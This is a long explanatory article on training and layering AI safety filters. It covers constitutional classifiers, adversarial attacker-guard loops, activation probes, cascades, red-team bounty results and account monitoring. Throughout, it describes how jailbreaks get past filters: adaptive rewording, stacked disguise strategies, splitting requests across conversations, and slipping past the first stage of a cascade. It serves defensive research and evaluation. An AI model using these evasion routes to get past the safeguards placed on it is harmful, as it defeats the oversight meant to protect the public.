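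But adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to lower a digit classifier's error rate on them from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists ways to reduce the trade-off, including extra unlabelled data and a loss function that balances accuracy on ordinary examples against stability near the decision boundary.

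For text models, most of the evidence suggests that adversarial training does little harm to ordinary performance. Howe and colleagues found that performance on ordinary data usually stayed the same or improved. Tamber and colleagues found that combined training raised the average benchmark score from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers. It lowered the score slightly for the smaller reward model, from 63.3 to 62.9, but raised it for the one with 8 billion parameters, from 66.9 to 67.8.

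This success is partly due to how the strength of each method was chosen, though. Tamber and colleagues set the medium strength at the value that gave the lowest loss on ordinary data, which makes a large drop in performance on that data unlikely. Most of their models also remained easy to fool with enough edits. Full protection might reduce performance more, as it does in the linear example.

Overall accuracy can also hide a rise in false alarms, which matters a great deal for filters. After Salman and colleagues adversarially trained their spam filter on all nine kinds of change, its accuracy on ordinary messages fell from 99.33% to 98.93%, a rise in errors they call marginal. The share of legitimate messages that the filter flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, about one in 18 flagged messages would have been legitimate before the training, and about one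 in seven after it.

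## Can filters trained on machine-made attacks keep up with new ones?

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of attacks, and people write them slowly. In Redwood Research's project, GPT-3's paraphrases outnumbered the excerpts that contractors wrote. Defenders have since come to use language models for most of this work, including writing harmful requests, harmless ones, and disguises meant to get past filters. A filter can therefore train on far more attacks than before, but most are variations on known attacks.

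### From written rules to a trained filter

The training data for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, started from a set of written rules. Sharma and colleagues call these rules a constitution. They list the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow, which can be close together. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers turned the rules into filters in five steps:

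1. A language model wrote requests covering every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Its developers had not trained it to refuse, but another model still checked for stray refusals and removed them.
2. Programs varied these texts without changing their meaning. They translated them, paraphrased them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined several such changes.
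3. For the first prototype, a language model also read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks based on them.
4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless texts collected by contractors.
5. They trained one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers.

The researchers can cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real examples. They did this when they moved from a prototype for several kinds of weapons to a second system for chemical weapons only.

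The output classifier needed special training because it scores an answer after every token. Each score should predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. In use, however, the highest score so far is what counts, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on a mixture of the two:

p = (1 − ω) · current score + ω · highest score so far

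If the scores after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest score so far is 0.7. With ω at 0.5, p is 0.5 at the third token. Training only on the highest score was unstable, because it corrects the score at just one position in each answer. ω therefore started at 0 and rose gradually to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, a brief false alarm in the middle of a harmless answer counted as a full mistake, as it would in use.

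### The first tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, but it relies partly on participants' own reports. None of their 113 submissions got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

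The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests. The test is good evidence that a very strict filter can withstand a long attack, but this one was too strict for any company to offer in a chatbot.

The second system was much less strict. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

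The filter would have wrongly flagged specialists' questions more often. It flagged 1.5% of the harmless chemistry questions in a standard knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of doctorate-level questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues think the problem will shrink as models improve.

Some of the techniques in the test also appeared in the training data, so the researchers set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques absent from that data. They describe the fall to under 5% as a result on held-out attacks. However, they set the classifiers' thresholds by checking which settings caught the most attacks in their jailbreak data. The 4.4% may therefore be slightly too low as a forecast for new attacks, though the effect is probably small because there were only two thresholds to choose.

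A bigger limitation is that the test contained only attacks its designers could think of or generate. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions. But when Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on all eight questions in that challenge. Three others also got past all eight, and none of the four did so before the sixth day. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge.

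The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have retrained them after the first success.

Anthropic has since improved on these results with its exchange classifiers.

### Why harmless examples help catch attacks

The rules about permitted content had a surprisingly large effect on security. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the data generated from these rules, using the contractors' harmless texts in both cases. Including the generated data improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%.

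A filter's threshold depends on how many refusals its developer will accept. Suppose the toy filter for negative film reviews wasn't trained on plot summaries. It may give a harmless summary of a film about a dull town a score of 1.2. If there are many such summaries, the developer has to raise the threshold above 1.2, which lets through a disguised negative review that scores 0.9. After training on summaries, the filter might score them below 0.2. The developer can then lower the threshold enough to catch the disguised review, even though the filter has learned nothing new about disguises.

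Machine-made examples can also make a filter worse if their labels are wrong. The researchers found that attacks invented by a language model improved the prototype, but they left such data out of the second system because many of the supposedly harmless requests were too similar to the forbidden categories and confused the classifier.

### An attacker and a guard that train against each other

Anthropic generated its training attacks from a list of known techniques. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the attacks change as the filter improves. Its attacker is a program with a pool of strategies for disguising requests. The program finds new strategies in public sources or makes them by combining and altering old ones, and keeps only those that work at least 80% of the time on a small test model. If one strategy fails, the program adds another on top, guided by a record of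 which combinations have worked before. The pool grew from 50 strategies to 200.

The filter started as Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard model that did well on public prompts in Young's test but badly on new ones. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker tried up to 20 disguises on each request, harmful or harmless, stopping when the guard misjudged one. If none worked, it kept the last attempt. Another language model discarded any disguised request whose task or correct label had changed. The guard then trained on the remaining requests and their undisguised originals, and the next round's attacks targeted the updated guard.

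Each round used only 500 examples, and 450 of them were harmless. Half of the harmless ones were disguised, so that the guard couldn't simply learn to treat every strangely worded request as an attack. Qi and colleagues tested what happens without them:

| Training data | Everyday questions passed | Harmless requests on sensitive topics passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless requests | 81.5% | 59.0% |
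| No harmless requests at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful requests than the full one, but only because they blocked more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The guard that caught the most attacks was the worst of the three overall.

Even the full version would need adjusting for a large chatbot, because it blocked 1.2% of questions about everyday physical tasks, 12 times the refusal rate at which Anthropic compared its own filters.

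### How much the loop adds

After all 20 rounds, the guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts, averaged over nine public collections. To find out how much of this came from the loop, Qi and colleagues trained other versions with the same amount of data:

| How the training attacks were made | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| No further training (original Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| In advance, by the final attacker | 89.6% |
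| Against the current guard, with a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Against the current guard, with a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| With a growing pool that ignored the guard's responses | 91.7% |
| With a growing pool that adapted to the guard | 95.0% |

A fixed set of attacks from a strong attacker, without any loop, produced nearly half of the 10.3-point improvement. Aiming the same 200 strategies at the current guard added 2.9 points, and letting the strategies evolve with the guard added another 2.5.

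Without feedback from the guard, a growing pool did slightly worse than the fixed pool of 200, perhaps because it had fewer strategies in the early rounds. The difference is less than a point, though, and the researchers list only one random seed for training, so it may be due to chance.

### Attacks the guard had not seen

Qi and colleagues also saved copies of the attacker and the guard at several stages and tested them against each other, with up to 60 tries per request. The attacker with 150 strategies got past the guard from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time. That guard was much like a filter that a company trains once and never updates. Later guards resisted the early attackers better, so training on new attacks had not weakened their defenses against old ones.

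The harder test used families of attack, defined by how they work rather than by their wording, that the researchers had excluded from the whole process. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests. The success rate was 54% against the early guard and 26% against the final one. It was 38% when the pool of strategies grew without feedback from the guard, and 49% when the pool was fixed at 50 strategies.

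Training against an attacker that responds to the guard also helped against unfamiliar attacks, cutting their success rate by about half. The comparison with the fixed pool exaggerates the benefit of the feedback loop, because that pool had only a quarter as many strategies. The difference is 12 percentage points when compared with the version without feedback, which is a fairer comparison.

A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 26% of the time, because the researchers generated the held-out attacks once and used the same ones against every guard, without adjusting them after a failure. Even at 26%, someone who tried a few different strategies would probably get through.

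The training also may not protect against a different attacker. Two earlier projects had trained language models to refuse harmful requests by having them compete with each project's own evolving attacker. DARWIN's attacker succeeded against these models in 92% to 100% of cases. These were chat models without a separate filter, so the figures don't apply directly to guard models, but they show that surviving one evolving attacker is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

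### Training a detector of machine-written text

Programs that detect machine-written text also have to keep up with new attacks, because people can ask a language model to make the text sound more human. Experiments on these detectors are cleaner than experiments on toxicity filters, because text that a machine has rewritten is still machine-written, whereas rewriting a toxic text can make it harmless.

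Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained such a detector on data sets of only 32 to 256 examples. A language model rewrote each text to sound more human, using the most human-sounding and the most machine-sounding texts in a growing collection as guides. A surrogate model, which learned to imitate the detector from its verdicts, chose the two guides. The detector and the surrogate trained in turns, so the rewrites could adapt as the detector improved.

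The detector learned to label both the originals and the rewrites correctly. A second part of its training compared its internal representations of each original and its rewrite, using a similarity c that is 1 when they point in the same direction. The penalty was

max(0, 0.9 − c) if both texts were machine-written

max(0, c − 0.3) if the original was human

If two machine-written texts have a similarity of 0.7, the penalty is 0.2, because they should be closer together. For a human text and its machine rewrite at the same similarity, the penalty is 0.4, because they should be further apart. These penalties give the detector more to learn from each pair than the labels alone, which matters when it has only 32 examples.

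The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 93.7 out of 100 across four data sets, about 5 points higher than the best of the eight detectors it was compared with. The researchers then attacked it in four ways, including paraphrasing, translation into German and back, and rewriting by a much larger language model than the one used in training. On average, the detector then missed 10.0% of the machine-written texts it had previously recognised. The best competing detector for each data set and training size missed 3.7 percentage points more.

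The quality of the rewrites in training mattered a great deal. Without the two guiding texts, the average success rate of attacks rose to 23.5%, and without the similarity penalty it rose to 20.8%. The effect was strongest on RAID, the hardest of the four data sets. These were the results there with 256 training examples:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
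| Ordinary | 90.6% | 28.5% |
| Adversarial, without guiding texts | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, full method | 92.4% | 20.1% |

Training on weaker rewrites more than doubled the attackers' success, although accuracy on ordinary texts rose slightly. The detector may have learned to recognise patterns typical of one weak rewriter and then accepted any text that lacked them. A developer who checked only accuracy on ordinary texts would have thought the training had worked.

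After training on one data set, the full method also classified 86.6% of texts from another correctly, while the other trained detectors were close to guessing or worse. But it made too many mistakes for uses where a false accusation would do serious harm. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, it caught 81% of machine-written ones on average, and only 33% on RAID after training on 32 examples. None of the four attacks adapted to the detector's responses, so the 10.0% again measures resistance to fixed attacks.

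### Retraining a filter that is already in use

A filter that can't anticipate every attack may still be useful if its developers can repair it quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for quickly repairing a guard model sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Previously, Sangfor's staff found each new threat, labelled examples and retrained the guard by hand, and could deal with three or four threats a month.

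In the new system, staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models use these to generate roughly 4,000 training texts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The current guard then classifies the texts, and the program adjusts the mixture to include more harmful examples if the guard mostly misses the new threat, or more harmless ones if it mostly blocks innocent requests on the topic.

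Updating the guard takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In its first two months as the company's main method, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

Updating this quickly still leaves gaps. If the 15 updates had each taken 16 to 24 hours and never overlapped, the company would have been working on an open weakness for 17% to 25% of the two months. That doesn't include the time before anyone noticed each threat, which could be much longer. The system can flag an unusual group of conversations only once it has at least 30 members. It relies on customers, researchers and the company's own testers to find new jailbreak techniques.

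A company can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, and an attacker who uses a new technique sparingly may produce fewer than the 30 examples. Examples of a widespread technique are much easier to collect, so this kind of retraining works better against mass misuse than against a single careful attacker.

### Steady progress or a gap that reopens?

The argument for steady progress is that each round of training improves a filter, even against attacks it did not train on. The DARWIN guard halved the success of unfamiliar attacks and kept its resistance to old ones. Ming and colleagues show that a company can run such updates routinely with little human work. Tests against attackers who adapt also provide some evidence. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) improved a guard for AI agents by evolving its written instructions alongside an attacker. This cut the success rate of adaptive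 attacks from 78.4% to 14.1%, though the guard could often check an action against a verified copy of the user's request.

One argument that filters will keep falling behind new attacks is that their results usually get much worse when the attacker can respond to them. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, reports that training a guard model against one type of attack cut the success of held-out variants from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, yet an adaptive search still beat the trained guard on 47 of 50 items. Similarly, attacks on Anthropic's filter had a low success rate in automated tests, but the company's public challenge produced a universal jailbreak within a week.

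Training may mainly remove the mistakes that are easiest to find. That would explain why ready-made attacks fail much more often afterward, while someone who searches for the remaining mistakes can still find them with more effort. Making attacks harder to find is useful because many attackers only copy published ones. But none of these studies shows a filter coming close to blocking new kinds of attack from the start.

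The DARWIN experiment comes closest to testing whether filters can keep up, but it used the same held-out attacks against every version of the guard. If retraining helps filters catch up with new attacks, each new family of attacks should succeed less often on its first day, against the guard then in use, than the previous family did on its first day. A company that regularly updates its filter could measure this from its own records.

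## What protects a system whose filter can still be fooled?

A company can't count on closing every gap in a filter before someone exploits one, so it adds other safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines classifiers with refusal training, limits on who can use the model, and monitoring of conversations afterward. Each safeguard helps only if it stops some of the attacks that get past the others.

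### When a second filter helps

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful texts. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful texts get past both. But if the second filter misses 60% of the harmful texts that the first lets through, 6% get past both. The second filter still stops 40% of the first one's misses, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the share of harmful texts that gets past both by a factor of six.

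Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, and it is 0 if the misses are independent. When both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a joint rate of 6% corresponds to ρ = 0.56.

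In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested filters on 560 actions that a filter should stop an AI agent from taking, and measured how often the filters missed the same ones. Some of the filters were language models, and another was a list of 174 text patterns.

| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
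| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern list and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Pairing a language model with the pattern list worked much better than pairing it with a second language model, even though the pattern list was the less accurate filter. Language models tend to share weaknesses, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that their errors become more correlated as they become more capable. Some actions are also hard for any filter to judge. Yang estimates that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation between language models' errors, depending on how one measures difficulty.

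A filter's own accuracy is a poor measure of how much protection it adds to a system. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern list, the list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the language models would have stopped all the newly caught actions anyway.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to get past the filters, yet the pattern list still missed 52.9% of one unfamiliar set of actions. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

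### Attacking seven safeguards at once

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker, a program that knew which safeguards it faced and kept rewording harmful requests until they got through. They protected Vicuna 7B, a small open model, with a guard model, two activation probes, two filters for unusual text, an instruction reminding the model to refuse, and a program that put several slightly altered copies of each request to the model and took a vote. The attack success rates over 300 attempts were:

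| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |
| Best of the other six, alone | 65% |
| The other six together | 57% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection, and the difference between 3% and 2% could easily be chance. The other six defenses together were slightly better than the best of them alone, but worse than expected from attacking each one separately. In those separate attacks, only 47% of the harmful requests got past each of the six.

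The assembled system also refused more harmless requests than separate tests of its safeguards suggested. Of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics, at least one safeguard refused 60 when the researchers tested the safeguards separately. The assembled system refused 83, because some safeguards changed the prompt that later ones worked with. Vicuna is an old model that is easy to jailbreak, so these rates don't carry over to current products, but they show why developers need to test the whole system.

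Even the 3% success rate against the guard model applied only to one kind of attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, although that attacker had only a thirtieth as many tries.

### A probe that reads every exchange

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 uses two filters that work on different data. A probe reads the internal activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it writes. A separate text classifier reads the request and the answer, but only when the probe flags something suspicious.

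After each token t, the probe computes a raw score and converts it to a probability of harm:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of weights and b is a constant, as in the toy filter. The probe worked best with activations from all the model's layers.

A single token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the researchers averaged the raw scores over the last 16 tokens:

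z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe doesn't raise an alarm. Harmful passages usually produce high scores for many tokens in a row. When deployed, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

Training also has to deal with labels that apply to whole exchanges, even though the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose the probe is learning to recognise negative film reviews, and two reviews both begin "The film opens in a small town", but only one turns out negative. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, which isn't negative at all. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by

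w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If there were only two positions, with scores of −4 and 2, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can then call a harmless opening harmless at almost no penalty, even if the text later becomes harmful. But a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets nearly all the weight. That suits a filter that stops the answer at the first alarm.

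On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%. This was nearly as low as the rate against a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The probe also needs almost no extra computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

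### Escalating instead of refusing

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the text classifier and combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a refusal. A false alarm from the probe usually uses some computation without bothering the user.

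In this arrangement, called a cascade, an exchange that the probe passes never reaches the classifier, so an attacker who fools the probe has beaten the whole system. If each filter could veto an exchange separately, the attacker would have to fool both. If the probe in a cascade misses 1% of attacks, the system misses at least 1%, however good the classifier is. Developers can reduce this risk by lowering the probe's threshold, which sends more traffic to the classifier.

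Most of the reduction in computation comes from the first stage. An earlier cascade used a small text classifier there, about a third the size of the second one, and escalated about 10% of traffic. It needed about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation of running the larger classifier on everything. The production system uses a probe that needs almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the figure to about 0.055, or an eighth as much. The earlier cascade already needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and better engineering, so the production system needs about 40 times less. According to Anthropic, this adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

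The refusal rate didn't improve in the same way. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In their first weeks, the exchange classifier had refused slightly less, at 0.038%, as had the earlier cascade, at 0.036%.

Google has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which the probe decides the cases that are clear either way and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

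Long prompts were the hardest problem for Kramár and colleagues. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the harmful ones. A probe that took the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 3%. But when a language model had reworded the attacks, the same probe missed 42%, and Flash missed 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

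### Do probes and text classifiers miss different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues compared how three filters, a probe and two text classifiers, ranked the red-teaming exchanges by harmfulness. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's ranking than the two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the text classifiers, so the difference probably comes from reading activations instead of text.

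The researchers chose the mix of scores that worked best on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well. A more serious concern is that red-teamers may have developed the attacks against Anthropic's earlier systems, which used only text classifiers. Such attacks would be better at fooling text classifiers than at fooling a probe. People who attack the combined system may find texts that fool both.

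*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a similar benefit in a different task. Adding a text classifier to a probe improved the results even when the classifier alone performed worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make somewhat different mistakes.

Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. In the experiment on Vicuna, however, a probe in the middle of the network caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 100 that the attack program had reworded. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, a similar probe still caught 49% of the reworded requests. The attacker in these experiments could check the probe's decision on every candidate rewording, whereas someone attacking Claude sees only whether the system as a whole stopped the answer. Part of a probe's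 protection may therefore come from keeping its scores secret.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that worked on at least six of the eight test questions, and none that worked on all eight.

That is the lowest rate of the four systems in the study, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none 48% of the time. At the rate of the oldest system, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the production system is 0.13 to 28 vulnerabilities per million attempts, which includes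 the oldest system's rate of 18.7.

Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If they were no harder to break than the oldest, a result at least this good would occur 4% to 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break. The production system's clear advantage over the two before it is its lower cost, and there is almost no evidence that it is harder to break than they are.

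The results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company let government red-teamers see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks.

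Experts have also gotten past other developers' safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier could work as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier is useless if a bug keeps it from working.

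### The trail a search leaves

An attacker looking for a weakness usually fails many times before finding one. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will block 99 on average before one gets through. A filter that judges each exchange separately doesn't use this history, but a monitor that counts blocked attempts can stop the search before an attempt succeeds.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, and a company suspends an account after its tenth blocked request. An attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of succeeding before the suspension (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 30 accounts, the attacker can make 300 attempts and has a 95% chance. The company therefore also has to recognise accounts controlled by the same attacker, for example by looking for similar prompts.

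In February 2026, UK AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but had triggered so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have lost access. So even if a filter is eventually fooled, the attempts it flagged earlier can expose the attacker.

Other attackers leave no such trail. Someone who develops an attack on a surrogate model, or copies a finished attack from the internet, may send the target only a few requests, all of which pass. If someone splits a request over several conversations, each piece may also look harmless to the filter. To catch this, a monitor has to search for patterns among the requests the filter allowed. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in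 a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

### Who keeps the records

A monitor can compare requests over time only if someone stores them. Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days, even for these businesses. Staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records every access. Anthropic may keep flagged material longer.

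Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular, and many customers in regulated industries found it hard to accept. In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing an alternative in which the data stay on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. According to Axios, OpenAI would receive a narrow warning signal without seeing the conversations.

Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of records that customers can keep in their own cloud storage. Warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026.

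This should work well when a thief has stolen a customer's login details, because the customer wants to know. It protects less if the customer is the attacker, or if one attacker works through several companies whose records are kept separate. Offering the system mainly to established businesses makes the customer less likely to be the attacker, since these businesses have more to lose.

### What countermeasures cost ordinary users

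Rate limits slow an attacker's search, but they also affect developers with good reasons to send many requests. Suppose an attack needs 100,000 attempts and each account may send 1,000 requests a day. The attack would take 100 days from one account, or a single day if split across 100 accounts. A company sorting a million film reviews would hit the same limit. Counting only blocked requests toward the limit would spare that company and still slow the attacker.

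A limit on blocked requests would still catch some legitimate users, because false alarms fall mostly on certain groups. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests can expect one block or none. But Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers flagged 26% of harmless doctorate-level chemistry questions. At that rate, a chemist would reach a limit of ten blocked requests after about 38 questions. A company that suspends accounts automatically therefore needs an appeals process or a way to verify professionals in advance. For now, Fable 5's classifiers block even authorized security testing, and Anthropic says this will continue until it can better restrict such uses to people it trusts.

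Retraining a filter after an attack can also make it stricter with everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It also trained a new classifier, and the model returned on 1 July.

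The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a programmer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer.
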